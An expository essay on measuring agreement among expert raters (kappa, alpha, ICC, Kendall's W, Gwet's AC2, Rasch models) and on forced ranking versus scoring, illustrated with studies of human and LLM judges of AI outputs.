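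The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, so the missing 0.07 is noise created by the instructions. The loss is small here because only one of the six pairs is a toss-up. If the experts saw no difference between any of the four outputs, forced rankings would give an average W of 0.33, while tied rankings would give no value because the numerator and denominator of W would both be zero. Forced rankings can also produce false agreement. Three experts who see no difference between B and C will still order them the same way a quarter of the time, so a unanimous ranking of B above C may be due to chance.

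Allowing ties has its own cost, because raters can use them in different places. Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings pair by pair, makes this visible:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂))

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each rater tied. On accuracy, Experts 1 and 2 put four pairs in the same order and none in opposite orders. But because Expert 1 tied outputs B and C and Expert 2 tied outputs A and C, tau-b is 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.8, rather than 1.

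### Agreement between scores

When one expert consistently scores higher than another, a coefficient for scores must either count the difference as disagreement or ignore it as a scoring habit. On clarity, Expert 1 gave the four outputs 4, 4, 3 and 3, and Expert 2 gave them 3, 3, 2 and 2. Both sets of scores put the outputs in the same order, but Expert 1's are always one point higher.

Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is the share of matching answers after a correction for chance:

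kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Plain kappa treats a near miss as a complete miss, and here it is −0.33. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is 0 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap between scores, and 0.33 if the penalty grows with the square of the gap. A paper that reports "kappa" without the weights therefore omits important information. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for satellite and map data, and on one criterion every disagreement was by a single level. Kappa with squared weights was 0.91 on that criterion, and plain kappa was lower.

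Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and copes with missing scores:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared gap between two experts' scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average squared gap between any two scores in the table, regardless of expert or output. For the clarity scores, these values are 1.33 and 1.58, so alpha is only 0.15. Other versions of alpha replace the squared gap with a different distance, for example when the labels are unordered.

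The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. ICC(2,1) counts differences in how harshly the experts mark as disagreement, while ICC(3,1) leaves them out. For the clarity ratings, ICC(2,1) is 0.33 and ICC(3,1) is 0.75.

The table applies all of these to the same scores. W and tau-b use the ranks that the scores imply, and weighted kappa and AC2 use squared weights. (AC2 belongs to a family of coefficients by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which the next part explains.)

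| Coefficient | Suited to | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | Rankings by a whole panel | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Tau-b, average of pairs | Rankings by two raters, with ties | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ICC(3,1) | Numerical scores, if only differences between outputs matter | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores, if levels matter | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, average of pairs | Ordered scores from two raters | 0.45 | 0.33 |
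| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores or labels, any number of raters, gaps allowed | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Gwet's AC2 | Scores that are nearly all alike, with reservations | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Which criterion shows more agreement depends on the coefficient. The first three rows show more agreement on clarity, because the experts put the outputs in similar orders. The other four show more on accuracy, because the experts' levels were closer together. A W of 0.8 in one study and an alpha of 0.5 in another therefore don't show that the first panel agreed more.

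Grouping the scores also changes alpha. If we count an accuracy score of 4 or 5 as a pass and anything lower as a fail, alpha for accuracy drops from 0.46 to 0.19, even though the experts' original scores are the same. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual guideline that alpha is acceptable above 0.667 and high above 0.8. These labels don't carry over to other coefficients such as W. Three raters who rank at random get an average W of about 0.33, which is already halfway to 0.667.

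Two coefficients together can be more useful than one. Jiang and colleagues had three experts with PhDs rate the usefulness of rubric items on a six-point scale, and found an alpha of 0.81 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.84. The small gap suggests that the experts used the scale in much the same way. In the running example, the gap between the two coefficients for the clarity ratings is 0.60.

### When nearly every score is high

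As AI outputs improve, experts give more of them top marks, which causes problems for kappa and alpha. Suppose two raters judge 20 items. Both give top marks to 18 of them, and each gives top marks to a different one of the remaining two.

Two raters agree on 18 of the 20 items, or 90%. But each rater gives top marks 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

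Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, explains that kappa uses each rater's own mix of labels, while AC1 uses the average share of each label across raters. With two labels, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of top marks. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 for ordered scores.

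Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) encountered this paradox in *From Judgments to Issues*, where two experts in Italian tax law scored summaries of 28 legal issues that a language model had extracted from court judgments. Their scores for the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11, while AC2 was 0.98.

The paper's averages show that one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and every other score was a 5. Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful measure. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark whose experts' scores also cluster near the top, uses AC2 for the same reason.

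That is fair if the claim is that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but not if the claim is that they can tell better summaries from worse ones, because they never marked down the same one. In the example with 20 items, two raters who each marked down one item at random would produce the same table 19 times out of 20, with the same AC1 of 0.89. AC2 can be even higher for random ratings. On a five-point scale with squared weights, a one-point gap counts as 94% agreement, and two raters who flipped coins to choose between 4 and 5 would have an expected AC2 of about 0.94.

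The low kappa therefore correctly reflects that the scores contain almost no evidence that the experts tell better outputs from worse ones in the same way, though with so few low scores there is little evidence against it either. The two kinds of coefficient have similar values when the labels are balanced. In *DistressBench* (2026), three clinicians judged chatbots' replies to people in crisis. When asked whether a reply calmed the situation, they answered "yes" a little under half the time, and kappa was 0.614 and AC1 was 0.623. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), by contrast, annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85.

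The full table of how often each pair of scores occurred is therefore the most informative thing to publish. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. Readers need the counts to interpret those zeros. Harder tasks, a finer scale or a comparison would help more than a new coefficient in finding differences between outputs.

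Low agreement on single outputs can also hide agreement about systems, which is the agreement that matters to someone choosing a chatbot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five experts used five criteria to score five chatbots' answers about company reports. Most average scores were near 4 out of 5. Within each chatbot's answers, alpha for conciseness was at most 0.05, so the experts hardly agreed about which answers were more concise. But if we rank the five chatbots by each expert's average conciseness score, W is 0.80. All five experts put Gemini last and DeepSeek first or joint first.

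### How much a small panel can show

Agreement coefficients are rough estimates when there are few raters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters score 60 chatbot replies to people who were venting or asking for advice. The raters scored how far each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation ("reframing"), or endorsed the user's view of it.

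| Behaviour | Weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The last interval ranges from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement. The first two overlap so much that we can't be confident the raters agreed more about soothing than about reframing.

The true uncertainty is larger still, because two raters' scores can't show how well two other clinicians would have agreed. In the running example, the Spearman correlation would have been 0.8 with a panel of Experts 1 and 2, but 0.4 with Experts 2 and 3. With three or more raters, an analyst can at least recalculate agreement with each one left out in turn. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* did this and found that its alpha of 0.57 stayed between 0.55 and 0.58, so the result didn't depend on any single annotator.

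The number of outputs that raters share also matters. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 449 chatbot answers, but only 82 were scored by more than one expert, and each pair of experts shared between 11 and 22. The paper therefore treats its agreement figures as exploratory.

A panel's average can be much more reliable than any of its members. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

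reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.5, half the variation in a rater's scores reflects real differences between outputs and half is noise. Averaging three raters cuts the noise to a third and leaves the real differences unchanged, so the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. It would be 0.83 with five raters and 0.91 with ten.

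In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grade had an alpha of 0.57, which is below the usual guideline, but the panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.80. The formula gives 0.80 for about three annotators. Both numbers describe the same data, so a paper has to state whether its figure is for one rater or for the average.

Averaging has limits. If one rater's reliability is 0.05, it would take 57 raters for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all three experts overrate long answers, averaging will not remove that error, because all their scores share it.

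Averages also complicate comparisons between people and LLM judges. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two clinical raters had a kappa of 0.40 with each other on endorsement, while two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the clinicians' average score. As Chi and colleagues point out, the average contains less individual noise than either clinician's scores, so it is easier to agree with. The higher kappas therefore don't show that the models outperformed the clinicians. A fair comparison would measure each LLM judge's agreement with one clinician at a time.

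### Harsh raters and inconsistent raters

Much of the apparent disagreement in scores comes from severity, the tendency of some raters to give lower scores across the board. On clarity, the three experts' average scores were 3.5, 2.5 and 4.0. If we subtract each expert's average from her scores, Experts 1 and 2 match exactly, and alpha for the panel rises from 0.15 to 0.77.

Subtracting severity makes sense for finding the best output, but not for deciding whether an output is good enough to publish, because the experts' different standards are then a real disagreement that subtraction would hide. Subtraction also requires the experts to have scored the same outputs. If Expert 2 had been given worse ones, her low average would not be evidence of harshness.

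Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, handle this more carefully. They estimate the outputs, the criteria and the raters together, so raters need only overlap enough to link them, and they don't assume that every step on the scale is the same size. The version for several raters is

log odds of a score over the next one down = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

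Each output has a quality, each criterion a difficulty, each rater a severity, and each step between neighbouring scores a threshold. A rater who is one unit more severe than another has 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this model to compare nine language models with human raters on hateful social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, from how negative it was to whether it called for genocide. Here, "quality" means how hateful the comment is, and a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, but their severity varied. The estimates were −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4.

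A judge's severity can change with the questionnaire. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. A severity correction based on one questionnaire may therefore not work for another.

Rankings remove differences in severity, but experts may still disagree because they value different things. Comparing a coefficient for ranks, such as W, with one for levels, such as alpha, helps to show which kind of disagreement a panel has. If W is high and alpha is low, the likely cause is severity, and clearer descriptions of what each score means may help. If both are low, the experts may value different things, or the outputs may be too similar to separate.

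### Why agreement does not prove validity

A judgment is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree even if their judgments are not valid, and asking about something obvious is a simple way to make them agree. For example, three experts who ranked essays by length would have a W of 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which applies W to neural networks instead of people, cautions that the coefficient measures agreement but not whether what is agreed on is interesting.

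A scale works properly only if its thresholds are in order, so that "strongly agree" takes more of the quality being rated than "agree" does. When they are out of order, at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice for any comment, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more of the quality. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models' thresholds were badly out of order on the questions about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide, even though the models had an alpha of 0.76 on the violence question.

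The models also agreed with each other more than the humans did on nine of the ten questions. On whether the comment was hate speech, for example, alpha was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for the humans. But the models' answers matched the median human answer least well on this question, which a researcher who looked only at their agreement would have considered one of their best. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training has taught the models to apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group.

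Agreement coefficients calculated within one group of raters cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares. Finding such an error requires an outside check, such as mistakes planted in the outputs or raters with different expertise. Chi and colleagues compared the judgments of ordinary people with those of two clinicians. The ordinary people's majority verdict missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinicians had found.

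## Summaries ranked without ties

In the coin-flip example, forbidding ties lowered the panel's agreement somewhat because it couldn't call two equally good outputs equal. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found signs of the same problem with real raters. The summarizers they tested are long out of date, but the experiment is still a clean test of forced ranking because raters judged the same summaries on the same criterion, and only the form of the answer changed.

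### Coherence and repetition

Steen and Markert used 100 news articles with five summaries each, four by AI systems and one reference summary that came with the article. They left out fluency because many systems were already too fluent to tell apart, so raters judged either coherence or repetition. For each criterion, raters used a seven-point scale in one experiment and ranked each article's five summaries from best to worst, without ties, in another.

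Each experiment had 60 raters, all native English speakers recruited online. The articles came in 20 blocks of five. Three raters judged each block, and each rater judged only one block. Every summary therefore received three judgments, for a total of 1,500 per experiment.

| Criterion | Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Scores | 0.22 | 0.96 |
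| | Forced ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Scores | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| | Forced ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking nearly doubled alpha for coherence but cut it by a third for repetition. The drop probably occurred because most repetition scores were 7, meaning no repetition. A rater can give a 7 to every summary without repetition, but must order them arbitrarily in a ranking that doesn't allow ties. If four of the five summaries have no repetition, this affects six of the ten pairs. Raters told Steen and Markert that the summaries were hard to rank because most avoided repetition well. This explanation is still partly a guess, since no experiment allowed ties in the ranking.

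The alphas for scores and ranks are also not fully comparable. Ranking removes differences in how harshly raters score, which tends to raise alpha. It also removes any agreement that one article's summaries are all better than another's, which tends to lower alpha.

Split-half reliability is a fairer comparison because it uses only each system's average result. Steen and Markert randomly divided the judgments into two halves with no raters or articles in common, correlated the systems' averages in the two halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. Ranking was again more reliable for coherence and less reliable for repetition, but the differences were small because each half averaged over about 30 raters and 50 articles. A panel of three experts would average over far fewer raters.

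The two methods also put the systems in nearly the same order. The order was identical for repetition, and for coherence only two systems swapped places, which did not differ significantly from each other. The systems' mean ranks ranged only from 2.41 to 3.51 for repetition, compared with 1.73 to 4.11 for coherence, which hints that repetition was hard to judge. But only the average scores, which ranged from 4.88 to 6.14 out of 7 for repetition, show that it was seldom a serious problem.

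Ranking took raters less time overall than scoring. For coherence, it also needed less rater time to get close to the full experiment's results. For repetition, ranking at first gave worse results than scoring did in the same amount of time, but it caught up as raters put in more hours.

### Many judgments from few raters

Steen and Markert also surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 in which people evaluated new summarizers. Those that tested for significance mostly used a t-test or analysis of variance, and both assume that judgments are independent, even when they come from the same rater.

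Suppose that two systems are equally good, but that each rater leans towards one or the other. The leanings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The gap between a rater's scores for the two systems also varies from article to article, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a study collects 300 such gaps, the true standard error of the average gap is

√(0.4² / number of raters + 2² / 300)

A t-test that treats the gaps as independent gives a standard error of about 0.12 no matter how many raters there are. The numbers are invented. The last column shows the approximate chance of finding a "significant" difference (p < 0.05) between these equally good systems.

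| Raters | Gaps from each | True standard error | Standard error in the t-test | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 37% |
| 60 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5% |

Steen and Markert got similar results from a simulation based on their real scores. They fitted a statistical model to the scores, set the differences between systems to zero, and used the adjusted model to generate artificial data. When three raters judged all 100 articles, the usual tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, eight times the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged only one article and the analyst averaged the scores for each article.

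The model behind the simulation is also the remedy. It is a mixed-effects ordinal model:

log odds of a score of c or lower = threshold for c − (system + rater + article)

The system term is a fixed effect, with one value for each system that applies to everybody. The rater and article terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Raters differ in how generous they are and how much they favor each system. Articles differ in how hard they are to summarize and how well they suit each system. The thresholds allow the steps on the scale to differ in size, as in a Rasch model.

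In this model, a gap between two systems is significant only if it is large compared with what the raters' leanings and the choice of articles could produce by chance. Steen and Markert ran the simulation only for scores, because the model can't generate rankings. For rankings, a bootstrap that resamples whole raters and whole articles serves the same purpose.

A simpler remedy is to average all the judgments in each block and run an ordinary test on the 20 averages, which are independent because no rater or article appears in two blocks. This requires planning, since raters who judge as many summaries as they like won't fall into separate blocks.

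With only three raters, the standard error in the invented example can't fall below 0.23, however many articles they judge. For comparing systems on a limited budget, Steen and Markert found that it is better to give each rater different articles than to have several raters judge the same summaries. A second opinion on the same summary averages out only the differences between raters, while a judgment of a new article's summary also averages out the differences between articles.

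Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion with professional translators, who marked errors in machine translations. The researchers measured how often a repeat of a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems. For the same number of ratings, one rating per translation gave consistently more stable results than two ratings each on half as many documents. Giving all the systems' versions of a document to the same rater helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English to German compared with assigning translations without that rule.

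If no two raters judge the same output, nobody can measure how well raters agree. A study can have more than one rater judge some of the outputs for that purpose and spend the rest of its budget on new articles. Someone who needs a reliable verdict on one particular output still needs several people to judge it.

### Subject lines for counselling emails

Ranking becomes harder as the number of outputs grows. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), Steigerwald and Albrecht compared eleven language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, on a small task from online counselling. Clients often give their emails subjects such as "Help", from which a counsellor can't judge how urgent the emails are. The models wrote new subject lines of up to six words for 23 invented email threads, 253 lines in all.

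The nine assessors were five counsellors and four AI models. Ordering eleven lines at once had proved overwhelming, so the assessors first sorted each thread's lines into Good, Fair and Poor, then ranked the lines within each category. The paper doesn't mention an option to declare ties, and the AI assessors had to give every line its own place. The ranking was therefore forced in practice, although lines in the same category shared a grade.

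Agreement between pairs of assessors, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. It averaged 0.54 between two counsellors and 0.68 between two AI models. A tau of 0.54 means that two assessors ranked about 77% of pairs of summaries in the same order.

These figures are probably too high, because Steigerwald and Albrecht first removed the lines that the assessors disagreed about. Alpha for the categories was below the usual guideline of 0.667, so they kept only lines that at least six of the nine assessors had put in the same category. This left 137 lines and raised alpha to 0.70. Such a filter produces apparent agreement even from random ratings. If nine assessors chose among three categories at random, about 13% of lines would pass, and alpha for those lines would be about 0.23. The filter also removed more than half of the Fair ratings, and lines in the middle are probably the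 hardest to rank.

The categories show absolute quality, which a ranking does not. Even the two best models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were rated Good in only 73% of their ratings. The ranking added little to the categories, because a model's average rank had a correlation of −0.97 with its share of Good ratings, as expected when every Good line automatically ranks above every Fair one.

Steigerwald and Albrecht conclude that categories are usually enough and that ranking is useful as a tie-breaker. Their main example is the tie at 73%, where GPT-4o had an average rank of 3.21 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 3.46. But after the filter, these averages came from only 15 and 11 subject lines, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In the other example, two models each had 54% Good ratings but different average ranks, and the categories already separated them because one had 12% Poor ratings and the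 other 22%.

### Weak preferences or noise?

The best argument for forcing a choice is that people can often detect a difference without noticing that they do. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) describes how the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested this on themselves. A device pressed on a fingertip, and the pressure either rose slightly and then fell, or fell and then rose. The subject had to say which, and rate his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant he had no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

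In three series of trials, answers given with zero confidence were right 62%, 70% and 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the third series, 93% of all answers had zero confidence, so offering an "I can't tell" option might have lost most of the data.

Something similar happens with documents. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, showed online workers pairs of web pages and asked which was more relevant to a search query. In one version of the task, workers could call two pages equivalent, and in another they had to choose. The study combined the answers of three or more workers for each pair. The table compares these combined answers with grades from trained judges, for pairs in which the judges had given the two pages different grades.

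| Workers' answer | Ties allowed | Choice forced |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as the judges | 62% | 81% |
| Tie | 31% | Not available |
| Opposite order | 7% | 19% |

When ties were allowed, they made up 31% of answers. Forcing a choice raised the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones by about 12, so roughly five in eight of the would-be ties became right answers, close to Peirce and Jastrow's rate at zero confidence. Workers also agreed more when forced to choose, with a kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.25 when ties were allowed.

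Part of the trouble was that workers disagreed about what counted as a tie. When Hui and Berberich measured agreement only on whether a pair was tied, kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. The answers were also often inconsistent: when at least two of the three pairs among three pages were tied, they were logically consistent only 32% of the time. A worker may see no difference worth mentioning between A and B or between B and C, but still see one between A and C.

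These results favor forced choice when the two items differ. But forced choice can't record a tie, such as when neither of two summaries repeats anything and the judge is comparing them on repetition. In Hui and Berberich's data, the trained judges gave the same grade to 27% of the pairs, and workers who could choose a tie called 60% of those pairs equivalent.

If raters choose at random with equal odds whenever they see no difference, the systems' estimated strengths move closer together, as they do when ties count as half wins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a model trained on such data to score outputs will incorrectly estimate how strong people's preferences are.

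Guesses may also be biased. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, point out that uncertain observers may favor whichever item came first or second. When observers are forced to choose, the analyst can't separate this habit from real perception. In their simulations, a third option for "undecided" gave more accurate estimates, and they call the forced format "unadvisable". However, the extra option needs a suitable analysis. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports simulations in which a "no preference" option narrowed the margins of error but introduced a bias when the analyst split each tie into two half votes.

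Forced answers can also hide why a group is divided. If half the raters choose A and half choose B, they may disagree strongly, or none of them may care. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for recording ties because shared indifference differs from disagreement. A single rater can also be undecided for different reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes a choice that is too trivial to matter from one where important considerations conflict. A rater torn between an accurate memo and a clear one faces such a conflict, but a forced ranking records her answer as if she had no doubts.

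Allowing ties doesn't guarantee people will use them. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave consumers pairs of identical potato chips, orange juices and cookies. Most reported a preference even though they could answer "no preference". Rating scales tended to produce only slightly fewer false preferences. People who have agreed to compare two things apparently feel they ought to find a difference.

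Comparing outputs side by side may also do more than banning ties to bring out weak preferences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had an LLM judge score chatbot answers separately from 0 to 100, and 60% of the 7,000 pairs tied. When the same judge saw both answers together and could still call a tie, it did so only 4% of the time. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favored one answer, the judge now picked a side in 98% of pairs and was right in 79%. Human raters may use a tie option far more often, as Hui and Berberich's workers did.

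Peirce and Jastrow's confidence ratings offer a way to keep both kinds of information. Peirce's error rate was 3% when he was most confident, then rose to 10%, 18% and 38% as his confidence fell, so the ratings showed which answers were more reliable. A panel can likewise rank its outputs without ties, then mark any adjacent outputs that seemed equally good. The analyst can count the marked pairs as ties or as weak preferences and check whether the choice changes the result.

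## The same chatbot answers rated and ranked

Steen and Markert's summarizers came out in nearly the same order whether raters scored or ranked them, but those orders were based on averages over 100 articles, which could hide disagreement about single outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two methods on single pairs of chatbot answers and reported that the methods gave different results about 60% of the time.

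The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model much weaker than current chatbots. For the human part of the study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of answers. Some workers scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and picked the better one, or chose "equally good/bad", which they were told to use sparingly. Both groups gave overall judgments, following the same guidelines to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgment.

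According to an appendix, 13 workers gave scores and 13 others gave preferences, with four workers for each item. A mismatch between a score and a preference could therefore come from the different methods or the different workers.

### What the 60% contains

To compare the two, Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into preferences. A pair scored 5 and 4 counts as a preference for the first answer, and a pair with equal scores counts as a tie. The table combines three workers' judgments for each item and gives percentages of the 500 pairs.

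| | Preference: tie | Preference: first answer | Preference: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Scores: first answer higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Scores: second answer higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The methods match on the diagonal, which adds up to 40.6%. The remaining 59.4% mixes two very different kinds of mismatch. GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs by both methods, produced a similar mix. (The human column below doesn't quite reach 100% because of rounding.)

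| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one method, preference under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper describes all of the mismatches as potentially "contradictory preferences", but the ratings and rankings favored opposite answers in only about one in seven of the pairs judged by humans. Giving two answers a 5 each doesn't contradict slightly preferring one of them. Ties were also likely on this scale, because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, so most of them shared just three possible scores.

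But the breakdown doesn't show that the methods agree well. When both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones 34% of the time for humans and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for coin flips. Matching the human scores and preferences at random, with the same number of ties, would still produce the same verdict 33% of the time. The actual rate of 40.6% is not much better (kappa = 0.11).

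GPT-3.5's ties also mean something different from a person's. Bansal and colleagues made the model choose between the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so many of these ties probably reflect an unreliable judge rather than two equally good answers.

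Later models have done better on this measure. In a small check by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4 had a mismatch of 50%. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch of 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, although they had chosen answers whose scores were spread evenly over the scale, which makes ties less common. They blame much of the mismatch on coarse scales. It fell to 15% when they gave the judge a finer scale, averaged over the scores it was likely to give, and settled comparisons in a new way.

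### Two methods or two groups of people?

People also disagree when they use the same method, and that disagreement is a baseline for the 60%. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's preferences with the majority preference of three others. They gave a full point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the human table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%.

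Scores matched preferences about as well as one worker's preferences matched other workers' preferences. This comparison slightly favors the scores, because combining three workers' judgments reduces noise. If the two methods measured exactly the same thing, we would expect a figure somewhat above 62.7%. The difference in method may therefore explain part of the mismatch, but ordinary disagreement among workers could explain most of it.

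Another appendix supports the same conclusion. Workers saw two answers side by side and scored both from 1 to 7. When Bansal and colleagues converted these scores into preferences and compared them with the scores for answers shown alone, 58% of pairs didn't match, even though both sets of judgments were scores. Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when they see answers together. That may be true, but the study didn't have a second group score the same answers in the same way, so we don't know how much mismatch to expect from noise.

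The reversed pairs were also closer in quality, with an average score gap of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 for pairs where both methods favored the same answer. Noise can most easily reverse close pairs.

There are still hints that people judge answers differently when they score them than when they compare them. In a smaller exercise, workers explained their choices. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that followed a long list of rules, and both of Alpaca's attempts broke several of them. The workers who scored the answers went through the broken rules and gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". A person who sees two answers can ask which is more interesting, rather than only checking one against the instructions.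 However, one example can't establish a general pattern, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people favor dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing.

### A test with random assignment

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) offers better evidence that the method itself matters. It reuses six of the Mechanical Turk experiments by Shah and colleagues, which randomly assigned workers to either score items or compare them, so the two groups should have been alike apart from their task.

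The researchers test whether direct comparisons and comparisons converted from scores could have come from the same source. For each pair of items, they calculate how often one beats the other in each set of data. They then combine the differences over all pairs into one number, which should be near zero if the underlying chances of winning are the same. To find out how large a number chance could produce, they pool the data, split it at random into two new sets and recalculate, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a result at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume Bradley-Terry or any other model of how people choose.

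With all six tasks pooled, there were 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones, and the p-value was 0.003. The separate tasks gave a mixed picture:

| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ages from photographs | 0.001 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 0.083 |
| Relevance of search results | 0.187 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.514 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| Distances between cities | 0.750 |

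Rastogi and colleagues call the first three tasks more subjective and conclude that the two methods differ more in subjective settings. Their results do not fully support this conclusion. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, and only the photograph task showed a statistically significant difference by itself. That task also has correct answers, unlike the tagline and search-result tasks.

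We also can't tell from a significant result what kind of difference there was. Shah and colleagues found that workers made somewhat fewer errors about age when they compared the photographs directly. If people see the same ages but are less precise when they write down numbers, the two sets of data will differ even though nobody has changed their mind about who looks older.

### When the same people do both

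The most direct way to compare the two methods is to have the same people use both on the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did this at Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), with about 7,000 usable pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators saw both answers and scored each one on five criteria, including helpfulness, on a five-point scale. They then picked the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

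The strength of annotators' preferences correlated closely (0.90) with the gap in helpfulness scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons therefore added information mainly when the scores were tied.

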